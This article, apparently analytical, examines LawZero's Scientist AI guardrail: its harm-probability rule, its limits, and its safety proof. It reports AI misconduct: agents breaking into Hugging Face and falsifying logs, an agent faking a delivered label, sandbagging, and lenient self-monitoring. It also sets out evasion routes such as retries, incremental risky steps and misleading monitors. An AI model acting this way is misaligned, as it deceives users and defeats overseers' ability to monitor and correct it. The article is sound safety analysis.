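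LawZero's toxin example shows why the default matters. The Scaffold withheld its answer of 55% because releasing it carried a 30% risk of harm. The rule compares that 30% with the risk of harm if the system stays silent, which LawZero doesn't give. If that risk were 1%, the added risk from answering would be 3.75, and the Scaffold would clearly withhold the answer. If it were 29%, because the user was likely to go ahead anyway, the added risk would be only 0.05, and the Scaffold would release the answer.

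The threshold also has to allow for errors in the estimates. If each estimate could be off by 0.3 in log-odds, the difference between them could be off by 0.6. To keep the real difference below 1, the Scaffold would have to block any action with an estimated difference of 0.4 or more. The errors will be hard to measure for rare harms, because checking whether one-in-a-million estimates are calibrated takes millions of comparable cases.

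### From answers to actions

The mathematics of the safety case, including its proof about the guarded system, covers only the release of predictions, but LawZero also intends the rule for agents. In the announcement of the paper, Iulian Serban, LawZero's senior director of research and development, said that Scientist AI would analyse "the actions, responses and history of other AI systems" and block those that might cause harm. LawZero also said in the announcement that the argument does not by itself cover agentic systems built on top of the Predictor.

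To extend the rule from answers to actions, developers would have to supply a default for each situation, because an agent halfway through a task may have no way to stop that is as simple as withholding an answer.

The Scaffold should also include the proposal, and who made it, in the Predictor's context, so that the Predictor can take the agent's likely motives into account. The formula treats an action as imposed from outside, which is right for working out its effects. But an agent's proposal to open a firewall, for example, is also evidence about what the agent plans to do next.

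A guardrail can let an agent try again after blocking an action. *OSGuard* (2026) describes one such guardrail, built by prompting an existing model, for agents that operate computers. The guardrail checks each action against the user's instruction and the current screen, and labels it allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks an action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same point.

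This lets honest work continue, but it also gives an agent more chances to get a harmful action through. If a guardrail misses a harmful action 1% of the time and the agent tries 100 versions of it, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, assuming the misses are independent. The Scaffold could limit the number of attempts and include earlier refusals in the context. After several refusals, it could call a person.

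### An earlier rule based on the worst plausible theory

The safety case builds on earlier work about blocking actions under uncertainty. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper limit on an action's true probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

The paper describes a committee of wise people who each hold a different theory, one of which is correct. If the members vote, the majority can overrule the one person who is right about a danger. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, its estimate can never be lower than the correct member's. But then anyone with a far-fetched fear could block every action, so the paper's method counts only theories that are plausible enough given the data.

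The main result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every action at every moment:

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | action, theory) among the plausible theories

A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a certain fraction of the combined posterior of itself and all the more probable theories. For the guarantee to hold, this fraction must be smaller than δ, the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, times the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior is 1 in 1,000 and the designers want to be 95% sure of the limit, δ is 0.05 and the fraction must be below 1 in 20,000. A theory with very little support can therefore still cause an action to be blocked. The designers would also have to guess the prior, because they don't know which theory is true.

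The paper has a simpler result for data that arrive independently from an unchanging source. If the predictor uses the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm, its harm estimate will be at least as high as the true value after enough data. The amount of data needed is unspecified, and an agent's data would rarely be independent because its actions affect what it sees next.

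Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times and learns which ones give the highest rewards, but the game explodes if a reward is too high, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Over 10,000 rounds, a guardrail that used even very implausible theories rejected almost every choice, so there were few explosions but the agent gained little reward. A guardrail that used only the most plausible theories allowed frequent explosions. One that averaged over all the theories allowed no explosions when its limit on risk was strict, but many when the limit was looser.

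The paper ends with six open problems. One is how to avoid excessive caution. Three are about computation: estimating the posterior, finding the most worrying plausible theory while the agent waits, and using partial theories because a complete theory of the world is too large. The last two are how to turn a harm described in ordinary language into an event that can be assigned a probability, and how to account for a neural network's errors, including any that the agent has learned to exploit.

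Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* suggests addressing the computational problems by training a network in advance to make the difficult estimates quickly. The Predictor is meant to be such a network.

The 2026 design uses the Predictor's estimate, which is meant to average over theories, instead of searching for the worst plausible theory. Because the design measures added risk in log-odds, a single theory that predicts harm can still strongly affect the result when harm is rare. Suppose 99 of 100 equally plausible theories predict that an action will leave the risk at 0.1%, and one predicts that it will raise the risk to 90%. The average is about 1%. Compared with a default risk of 0.1%, the log-odds of harm rise by about 2.3 (using natural logs), so a threshold of 1 would still block the action.

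### Who decides what counts as harm?

In the safety case, harm is any event that the designers name, such as an AI system taking actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to humans and admit that a definition that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

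They reply that the definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the Guardrail and their analysis of the system. Gaps in the definition shouldn't distort the Predictor, which isn't trained to avoid the named harm. But the agent may still find harmful actions that the definition leaves out. For example, a Guardrail that checked only for physical injury would probably not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face.

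Even a sensible definition contains vague words. Suppose an agent wants to switch off a computer's activity log for ten minutes during an upgrade. It is unclear whether this "meaningfully" reduces people's ability to inspect the computer. If the Predictor gives a 20% probability to a reading under which any gap in the log counts, and the gap is harmless under the other readings, it will estimate a 20% risk of harm. The February 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues was stricter. It proposed estimating the probability that an action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible reading, which would be 100% here if the strict reading counts as plausible.

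Learning about harm from records is also difficult because "someone was hurt" and "the log shows that someone was hurt" fit the data equally well as long as the records are correct. If an agent tampers with the log, new data will favour the second meaning, which is the wrong one. The cautious rule in the 2024 paper is likely to keep considering both meanings until the first act of tampering. If the first meaning also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block that act before the records become misleading.

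Companies would presumably want some say over the list of harms, because they know their own systems and would bear the cost of blocked work. That would also let them leave out harms to other people. LawZero's design makes the list explicit, so outsiders with access could examine it, but the design does not specify who writes it.

### Small steps that add up

A series of actions can cause harm even if the risk of each one is acceptable. In the simulated game, explosions were frequent with a limit of 10% risk per choice, even when the guardrail used the true risks. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has about a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

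The log-odds rule has a similar weakness because it compares each action with a default available at that moment. Suppose an agent starts with a one-in-a-million risk of causing a data theft, and each step raises the log-odds by 0.9. With a threshold of 1, the Scaffold allows every step, and after fifteen steps the risk is about 42%.

A good Predictor should often detect the danger earlier. If the first step looks like part of a plan to steal data, its estimated risk should include the steps that are likely to follow. But the formula assumes that the Guardrail will keep checking later decisions. An early step may therefore get a low estimate because the Predictor rates a later check as likely to stop the plan, which is fine only if that check works.

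Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the total risk that the system adds over its whole deployment. The rule for single decisions does not guarantee that the system will stay within this limit, so developers have to check this separately or assume it. One suggestion is a risk budget that the system gradually uses up. If the budget for a hundred-step task were 2 in log-odds and the Scaffold divided it equally, each step could add only 0.02. The Scaffold would then block any action that raised the odds of harm by more than about 2%, a threshold that is probably smaller than the error in the estimates. A running budget would let the agent take more risk on a few important steps, but the agent might then use up the budget before finishing the task.

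Budgets are also hard to apply to groups of agents. Each of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could have stayed within its own budget while contributing a small part of the attack. The Scaffold would need a shared record of what all the agents were doing and a shared budget for them. Resetting the budget for each new task would cause the same problem, because an agent could spread a harmful plan over several tasks.

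### When doing nothing is dangerous

The safety case assumes that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always true, and that an agent needs a conservative default when its proposed action looks riskier.

Suppose an agent controls the cooling of a chemical reactor that is overheating. Doing nothing carries a 30% risk of an explosion, and opening a relief valve carries a 2% risk. If the default is to do nothing, the Scaffold allows the agent to open the valve, because that adds no risk compared with the default. But the Scaffold would also allow an action with a 25% risk. If the default were to open the valve, the 25% action would add 2.79 in log-odds and the Scaffold would block it. The default should therefore be the safest option the developers know of, so they have to think about emergencies in advance.

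An agent might also make its default, stopping, dangerous. For example, an agent moving hospital records to a new database could delete the old copy before the new one was complete. Stopping would then put patients at risk, so almost any way of continuing would look safe by comparison. The Scaffold would have to block the deletion or require a backup that makes stopping safe.

In the February 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues proposed rejecting any request that depends on an extremely unlikely situation, since the Predictor's estimates may be unreliable there. This helps against an agent that uses strange circumstances to justify breaking a safety rule, but it could also block a legitimate request in a real emergency, since those are unlikely too. The plan also allows the guardrail to refer a case to a person or hand over to a simpler AI with narrower limits. For the reactor, the simpler AI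 seems better, because a person may not answer in time.

### Cost and delay

Checking every action could take a lot of computation, because the system needs two estimates for each named harm, one for the action and one for the default. If a company names 20 harms and the system averages each estimate over 50 sets of explanatory statements, a single action requires 2,000 evaluations. Each evaluation might also need a very large model, since the guardrail has to be as capable as the agent.

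In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if Scientist AI is just as capable and costs about as much to run. One answer is that checking a plan can be much easier than finding it. An agent may explore hundreds of possibilities before it proposes an action, but the Predictor has to judge only that action. This saves money only if each check is fairly cheap.

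The Scaffold could reduce computation by using the Predictor's immediate estimate for routine actions and the Explainer only in doubtful cases, but a dangerous action that looks routine would then never get the slower check. It could also reuse the estimate for the default when an agent proposes several actions from the same point.

A bank transfer can usually wait a minute for a check, but a self-driving car, which the February 2025 plan mentions as a possible use, has to brake at once. Its developers would need to do most of the checking before anyone drives it. Under the plan, Scientist AI would look for dangerous cases and suggest safer behaviour during the agent's training, as well as check actions later.

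### False alarms

When harmful actions are rare, most blocks can be false alarms even if the error rate is low. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. If the Guardrail blocks 1% of the harmless actions, that is about 10,000 wrong blocks a day. Even if it also catches all ten harmful actions, only about one block in a thousand is correct.

If a person spent five minutes on each blocked action, reviewing them all would take more than 800 hours a day, or about 100 full-time reviewers. After hundreds of false alarms in a row, many reviewers would probably start approving actions without reading them carefully. To wrongly block only ten actions a day, the Guardrail would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%.

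Even an honest Predictor would face this problem, because the evidence may be too weak to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Ball and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some AI models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient outside filter can distinguish from safe ones. The proof uses artificial models, but it shows that a guardrail sometimes has to block both kinds of output or allow both.

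In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggested reducing excessive caution by having a mentor show the agent safe ways to act. Theories under which these ordinary actions are harmful should then become less plausible. This would help more with routine work than with new tasks, for which the mentor has no examples to show.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be and how much a block disrupts the agent's work. A thousand wrong blocks may be acceptable to prevent one pandemic, but not to prevent one misdirected email. A company could therefore set a stricter threshold for actions that might cause a pandemic than for those that might misdirect an email. It could also, by default, let the agent continue with other work while it waits, so that a wrong block delays it by minutes instead of a day.

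## Could it recognise a deceptive motive?

The Guardrail can block an action without knowing why the agent proposed it. News reports often treat blocking an action and identifying the motive behind it as one task. TRT World's headline at the June 2025 launch described an AI that would "detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans", which requires a judgment about motive. In July 2026, LawZero described the Guardrail only as judging whether other systems' actions and responses might cause harm.

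An agent can cause harm without deceiving anyone, for example by announcing that it will delete a customer database and then doing so. It can also deceive people without causing much harm. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to the user's friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

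Zhang and colleagues call the second report deceptive because it misled the user about what had happened, but they leave open whether the agent meant to mislead. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which studies how language models' confidence relates to deception, sets a stricter standard. Its automated judge labels behaviour deceptive only if there is evidence of an attempt to mislead somebody. This excludes open wrongdoing, ordinary errors, and deceptive plans that the model considered and rejected. The same detector's measured accuracy could therefore differ greatly between the two standards.

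### Inferring a motive

In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so we can only estimate how likely they are. "The agent is concealing something" would be a latent variable, and the agent's stated reasons would be communication acts.

This is the technical meaning of the comparison with a psychologist. In his talk to researchers, Bengio gave the example of a job candidate who says "I agree with you". The data would record only that the candidate said it. Possible explanations include "the candidate agrees" and "the candidate wants the job". Suppose half the candidates agree, and that 95% of those who agree and 80% of those who don't would say they do. The remark then raises the probability of agreement only from 50% to 54%. In an anonymous survey, where perhaps 10% of those who disagree would claim to agree, the same words would raise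 it to 90%.

The same reasoning applies to an agent. Suppose the prior probability that an agent is concealing something is 1 in 1,000. It deletes a record, which it would do with probability 0.5 if it were concealing something and 0.01 if it were not. Bayes' rule gives:

P(concealing | deletion) = (0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.048

The deletion makes concealment about 48 times more likely, raising its probability to 4.8%, but the agent is still probably innocent. The table shows how each further piece of evidence, taken alone, would change that probability. All the figures are invented.

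| Further evidence | Chance if concealing | Chance if not | New probability of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent says the deletion was routine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.8% |
| It separately deletes a second record | 0.5 | 0.01 | 71% |
| It reports that a failed test passed | 0.4 | 0.004 | 83% |

The agent's explanation does not change the probability, because an innocent agent and a guilty one would both give it. The second deletion counts fully as further evidence only if the agent decided on it separately. If one command removed both records, the probability should stay near 4.8%. If company policy required every agent to delete records of that age, innocent agents would delete them as often as guilty ones, and the probability would fall back to 0.1%. The Predictor could take that policy into account only if the Explainer proposed it as a possible explanation.

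The Scaffold could block the deletion without settling any of this. Suppose the record is the only account of a fault, and the harm to prevent is that nobody repairs it. The Predictor might put that risk at 60% if the agent is concealing something and 5% if it is not:

0.048 × 0.60 + 0.952 × 0.05 ≈ 0.076

Most of the 7.6% comes from the innocent case. If keeping the record and asking an engineer carried a risk of 0.5%, the log-odds rule with a threshold of 1 would block the deletion even if the agent were certainly innocent.

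Motive matters more when an action looks harmless by itself. Copying a file to a shared folder may be ordinary work or the first step of a theft, and the agent's likely motive changes the forecast of what it will do next. Bengio worries most about intended harm because, he says, a mistake by an AI might kill somebody, but getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long period.

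A long series of actions also leaves more evidence. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in its reports and all of them make its work look better. If errors were equally likely to go either way, this would happen about once in a million times, so chance is a poor explanation. The agent may be hiding bad work, or it may simply have learned from reward training to claim success. The Predictor could distinguish the two by looking at whether the agent makes fewer false claims when it expects a check, as an agent hiding bad work should. Suppose three of ten reports are false when the agent expects no check, and none of ten are false when it expects one. An agent that lies in 30% of reports it expects to go unchecked and 2% of those it expects to be checked would produce this result about 8.5 times as often as an agent that makes false claims 15% of the time regardless.

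### What current detectors catch

Researchers have tested detectors that read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or the activity inside a neural network. To test detection from actions, Zhang and colleagues gave nine models 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task put the agent under pressure, such as an instruction from an apparent authority or a tool that returned faulty data. An AI judge then compared the agent's reports with logs of its actions.

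Among the runs on which the judge could reach a verdict, it found misleading reports in 25% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of the 472 by Claude Opus 5. For most models, the misleading reports were mainly plain falsehoods that the logs contradicted. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested and misled the user in 16% of its own runs. These rates therefore depend on the kind of monitor that LawZero distrusts, although checking a report against a log is much easier than judging intent.

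Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations in 24 test environments to measure how well a monitor could predict aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, but they did very poorly on one task about sycophancy.

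OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". This helped, but less so when the monitor saw only the models' replies and not the new reasoning behind them. The result fits LawZero's plan to treat an agent's account of itself as weak evidence.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested openly available models with misleading hints to measure how much information a monitor loses by reading only the answer. When a model's reasoning acknowledged that a hint had influenced it, the answer left this out 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint, so even a monitor with access to the reasoning can lack the relevant information. These omissions aren't necessarily attempts to deceive.

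Other detectors use probes, which are small statistical classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues replayed agents' transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activity. They tested them on 332 transcripts from Gemini models, 37 of which contained outright falsehoods. The probe for falsehoods scored 0.979 on a measure called AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random deceptive example above a random honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The share of deceptive transcripts that the probes caught was less impressive when Zhang and colleagues allowed few false alarms:

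| False alarms allowed per neutral turn | Falsehoods caught | All types of deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than the figures in the first column. The probes also read one model's activity while it processed another model's transcript. They may have detected signs of falsehood in the text, so the result does not show that a probe can find a hidden intention inside the agent that wrote the transcript.

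One probe may not be enough for every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the best single probe improved a similar accuracy score by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger gain came from choosing the probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggested that developers could achieve it in practice if they knew which type of deception to expect.

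All these figures depend on correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. OpenAI met a version of this problem when it tested whether monitors could spot sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). Detection seemed to get worse late in a training run, but Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later found that many of the wrong answers labelled as sandbagging were probably genuine mistakes, which the monitor had been marked down for not flagging.

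Scientist AI would face the same difficulty. Its developers could check whether its forecasts of an agent's actions came true, but they would have no verified record of the agent's motives to check its judgements against.

### Do language-model monitors share the agents' faults?

Bengio fears that a monitor trained the same way as the agent might itself deceive people. Even if it didn't, it might make the same excuses for bad behaviour that the agent makes.

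There is good evidence that models judge their own actions leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate their own actions, such as changing software or sending confidential emails, both in the conversation where they had taken them and in a new one. The models tended to rate the actions as safer or more correct in the original conversation. AUROC for separating working code from faulty code was 0.99 when models judged their own code in a new conversation, but 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in a single reply. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. More reasoning did not reliably help.

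But the bias was much weaker or absent when a model judged another model's actions, and telling a model that it had written something did not produce the bias. Developers can avoid much of the problem by giving the monitor a fresh conversation, which doesn't require a new kind of AI. Khullar and colleagues also think the bias probably has a different cause from deliberate collusion between AI systems, although the effect is similar. Their results support LawZero's concern about shared faults, but not the stronger claim that current monitors lie to protect agents.

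LawZero would need to test its own system for this bias. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, summarized a plan in which one model acts as both agent and guardrail by answering different kinds of questions. The Predictor's lack of memory between queries should help, because it would not be continuing a conversation in which it had proposed the action. But the Scaffold might include the conversation history in the query, so the developers could not assume the bias was gone.

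The case for existing monitors is that they already work well enough to be useful. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, by reading its reasoning. By April 2026, according to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI was using such monitors on its most advanced reasoning models and on agents inside the company, which they called "a practical safeguard today". They argue that a monitor doesn't need a complete record of the agent's thinking because it can fill in missing steps from knowledge it shares with the agent. If an agent multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor can still follow the calculation.

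OpenAI calculated that its monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in, which also supports this case. Bengio replies that companies are playing a "cat-and-mouse game" in which a clever enough AI will find a way past each fix. Wiblin expects companies to automate AI research and feel reassured when the AI monitors itself and flags nothing. That would be poor reassurance if the monitor would have flagged nothing whether or not there was a problem. For current agents, though, existing monitors have measured error rates, while the advantage of LawZero's design depends on training that LawZero has not yet carried out at full scale.

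### What an honest monitor could still miss

An honest monitor would still need to be capable enough to recognise deception. OpenAI found that larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and that monitors improved when they reasoned for longer. They improved faster with extra reasoning when they could read the agent's own reasoning. How capable a monitor needs to be therefore depends partly on what it can see. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini effectively because o3-mini had written down what it was doing. If future models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, Bengio's view that a monitor must be as capable as the agent becomes more plausible.

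OpenAI tries to keep the written reasoning informative by not applying strong training pressure directly to it. Monitoring did not become much harder in two large reinforcement learning runs, but OpenAI warns that much larger runs could change that. LawZero's design would treat written reasoning as another communication act, so the Predictor would have to estimate how closely it reflected what the agent was doing.

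A newly trained agent also has almost no history from which to estimate its motives. In the deletion example, a prior of 1 in 100 would give a 34% probability of concealment, and a prior of 1 in 10,000 would give 0.5%. The rates in *AgentDecept* range from zero to 25%, so a prior taken from another company's model could be very misleading. Human writing describes human motives in great detail, but an AI system's motives may be different.

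Bengio and colleagues assume that the causes of future events have counterparts in past data. This assumption is reasonable for physics, and probably for an agent that cheats in familiar ways, but much less certain for a new kind of AI. They acknowledge that the data may contain too little information to identify the relevant dangers, even with the exact posterior. An honest Predictor's estimate of the motive should then be uncertain, and the Guardrail would have to rely mostly on the likely harm.

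More test data may not solve this, because agents may notice that they are being tested. OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation of its evaluations. If a deceptive agent recognises tests and passes them as often as an honest one, even a thousand passes would not change the probability of deception. Scientist AI could treat "the agent thought this was a test" as another latent variable and give the results less weight. That would prevent false confidence, but the developers would still need evidence from ordinary use.

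The agent writes much of the text that a monitor has to judge, and may intend some of it to mislead the monitor. Bengio and colleagues expect that recording such text as something the agent said would give only partial protection. Ball and colleagues are more pessimistic about a related use, arguing from their theorems that a Scientist AI screening requests to a more powerful agent could not reliably block every harmful one.

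Records from servers and tools would be better evidence than the agent's own account, as long as the agent could not change them. The OpenAI agents falsified records of their own commands in July 2026, so even an honest monitor that relied on those records could have reached the wrong conclusion.

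## What does the 2026 safety proof establish?

LawZero's plan depends on training producing an honest monitor, though even an honest monitor can miss a deceptive agent. In the July 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues prove in a few lines that, under certain assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the share of dangerous Predictors among random ones with about the same amount of error. The second is the factor by which training can raise that share. Nobody can currently calculate either number.

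### The idea without the mathematics

If trainee pharmacists sit a 100-question exam with ten questions about lethal doses, a candidate who gets exactly those ten wrong is dangerous but scores 90%, the same as many harmless candidates. If mistakes fall at random, about one in 17 trillion candidates with ten mistakes will have missed exactly those ten. A school that looks only at scores has no reason to prefer that candidate to the others.

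The argument about Predictors is similar. Serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, and few Predictors with a given amount of error would have errors that fit together in this way. Training would not favor those few, because it never scores a Predictor on the effects of its answers.

The exam also shows how the argument could fail. If one lecture covered all ten questions, everyone who missed it might get all ten wrong. Dangerous candidates would then be far more common than one in 17 trillion.

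### What counts as dangerous

The designers name a harm, H, and set a limit on how much the system may add to its risk over the whole time people use it. Bengio and colleagues measure the added risk of a Predictor Q by comparing its use behind the Guardrail with a system that withholds every answer:

added risk of Q = max(0, logit P(H | Q in use behind the Guardrail) − logit P(H | every answer withheld))

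Q is dangerous if its added risk is above the limit. Suppose the probability of the harm is 1 in 10,000 if the system stays silent and 5 in 10,000 if people use it. The log-odds rise by 1.61, so Q is dangerous with a limit of 1 but acceptable with a limit of 2.

P stands for the exact posterior, so the definition measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the data. If nothing in the data suggests that a new compound is poisonous, a Predictor that classifies it as safe is not dangerous in this sense, even if the compound turns out to kill people.

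The definition also doesn't depend on motive. A Predictor counts as dangerous if it adds too much risk, whether it has a hidden goal or an accidental bias.

### The theorem and its proof

Training error, or loss, measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the exact posterior. A loss band is a narrow range of loss, together with all the Predictors in that range. The proof uses bands because a low loss does not rule out danger. For example, 10,000 wrong answers to a billion questions is an error rate of only 0.001%. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions a minimum weight, which increases the loss from errors on those questions but does not exclude them.

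Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks have random weights. Let C be the largest factor by which training raises the share in any band, at any step. The theorem says that at every step of training:

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

To prove it, sort the possible results of training by band. Before training, the dangerous share in each band is at most R. Training multiplies that share by at most C, so it is at most C × R afterwards. The overall chance of danger is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to end up in each band, and an average cannot exceed its largest possible term:

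P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | band) × P(band) ≤ C × R × Σ P(band) = C × R

The last step works because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. An invented example with three bands shows the calculation:

| Band | Dangerous share at the start | Factor from training | Dangerous share after training | Chance of ending in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High error | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
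| Medium error | 1 in 2,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 30% |
| Low error | 1 in 10,000,000 | 50 | 1 in 200,000 | 60% |

The actual chance of a dangerous Predictor here is about 1 in 53,000. The theorem gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 because it multiplies the largest share (one in a million) by the largest factor (100), even though the two come from different bands.

If the largest factor were a million instead, the limit would be 1. That tells us nothing, since no probability is greater than 1.

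The theorem formally requires only that C be finite and that training never reach a kind of Predictor that random weights could not produce. In a band where one Predictor in a million starts out dangerous, a C of one million is always enough, because the dangerous share cannot rise above 100%. The theorem could hold even for a terrible training method, with a bound too large to be useful. Any reassurance has to come from the separate arguments that R and C are small.

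### The chatbot and its 20,000 zeros

To show why R might be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of initially healthy users. They think this would probably require gradual influence over many messages, and the Guardrail would have to wrongly judge each one safe.

They take 100 users with 100 critical messages each, so the Guardrail has to make 10,000 errors. Suppose that 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any particular one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that would make all of them would be:

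0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The 1% is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. R is the actual share of dangerous Predictors, however their errors are related. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has learned that warm, agreeable messages are always harmless. If the chatbot does harm through such messages, this mistake could cause all 10,000 errors. R would then be at least 1 in 1,000, and a factor of 1,000 from training would be enough to make the bound guarantee nothing.

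Bengio and colleagues reply that a broad mistake also affects many other answers, which raises the Predictor's error and tends to move the Predictor into a different band. The mistake is then easier to notice, and the higher error gives training a signal to correct it. But R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, so a high-error band full of them would still make the simple bound useless. The paper's appendix gives a tighter bound that treats each band separately.

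### A geometric argument for rarity

The appendix treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question it might answer. In the simplest case, the arrows in a band all have the same length and are equally likely to point in any direction, so few of them point mainly along the dimensions that matter for a particular harm.

Let d be the number of dimensions, u the fraction of them that matter for the harm, and v the fraction of the squared error that must fall on those dimensions for the Predictor to be dangerous. If v is larger than u:

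dangerous share ≤ e^(−dD/2), where D = v ln(v/u) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − u))

Suppose 10,000 out of a million questions matter. On average, 1% of a Predictor's squared error will fall on those questions. If a Predictor must have 2% of its error there to be dangerous, the share of Predictors that are dangerous is at most about 10^−850. If it must have 10%, the share is below 10^−31,000.

Training can raise the share if something it responds to, such as the size of its corrections to the network, happens to correlate with danger. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of this increase to be roughly proportional to the number of errors that must line up. If the natural logarithm equalled that number, 10,000, the share would grow by a factor of about 10^4,343. For a starting share of 10^−850, this would push the bound above 1, so it would guarantee nothing. A starting share of 10^−31,000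 would still be only about 10^−27,000, before two other corrections in the formula.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how concentrated the harmful errors have to be, which nobody has established for a real harm. It also depends on errors pointing in many different directions, but real networks tend to treat similar questions alike, so their errors cluster. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors may no longer be rare if many Predictors share the kind of error that causes harm and training hardly penalizes it.

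### Do random networks tell us much about trained ones?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, a few months before the paper came out, Bengio said the guarantee protects against anything that a randomly initialized neural network could do only by incredible luck, and he suggested that this includes evil behavior.

A random network is also of little use, because it cannot forecast rain or assess a chemical without training. The theorem's comparison is fairer because it covers only random networks that happen to have the same error as the trained one. But when that error is low, such networks are almost impossible to find. Somebody guessing the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions would get 900 right less than once in 10^159 attempts. For Predictors as accurate as LawZero wants to use, nobody could estimate what share are dangerous by drawing random networks and counting.

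People already disagreed about what such counts can show. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for expecting schemers, which are models that pretend to share their trainers' goals to gain power later. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to pretend, and a model with any of them could do well in training. Only a few goals match what the trainers wanted, so training seems to have more ways to produce a schemer than an honest model. Carlsmith thought this made scheming a serious possibility, but he did not treat the count as a literal probability.

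Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this reasoning in their 2024 essay *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*. They pointed out that a similar argument would imply that neural networks cannot learn anything general. Most ways to fit a set of training examples give wrong answers to new questions, but trained networks often answer them well. The count is misleading because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

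LawZero also uses a counting argument, but it reaches a reassuring conclusion because it counts the patterns that a dangerous Predictor's wrong answers could form, rather than the goals a network might have learned. A dangerous Predictor has to give some wrong answers, which training penalizes, whereas a schemer in Carlsmith's sense can behave perfectly during training and avoid any penalty. Counting goals could give a less reassuring result, because a single hidden goal could produce thousands of coordinated errors.

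Belrose and Pope's objection weakens the case that C is small, but it does not refute the theorem, since C accounts for whatever training favours. Bengio and colleagues argue that training has no signal for dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. But ordinary training scores only the training examples, so it has no direct signal for correct answers to new questions either. It still produces networks that answer new questions well, probably because it favours simple patterns. If a dangerous bias were simple, training might favour it for the same reason.

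Random weights may already favour simple patterns before training starts. The effect would then increase R instead of C, which would not help because the bound depends on their product.

LawZero has a reasonable answer for most subjects. A simple bias that makes many predictions wrong would conflict with the data, and training would tend to remove it. The more likely danger is a bias that affects only subjects with few records, which include the behaviour of new kinds of AI agents.

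In the interview, Bengio said that measures such as adding random noise to training would help secure the guarantee. The paper says only that noise may keep training from concentrating on dangerous Predictors, and that the effect on C still needs theoretical and experimental study.

### The ideal posterior has to be safe too

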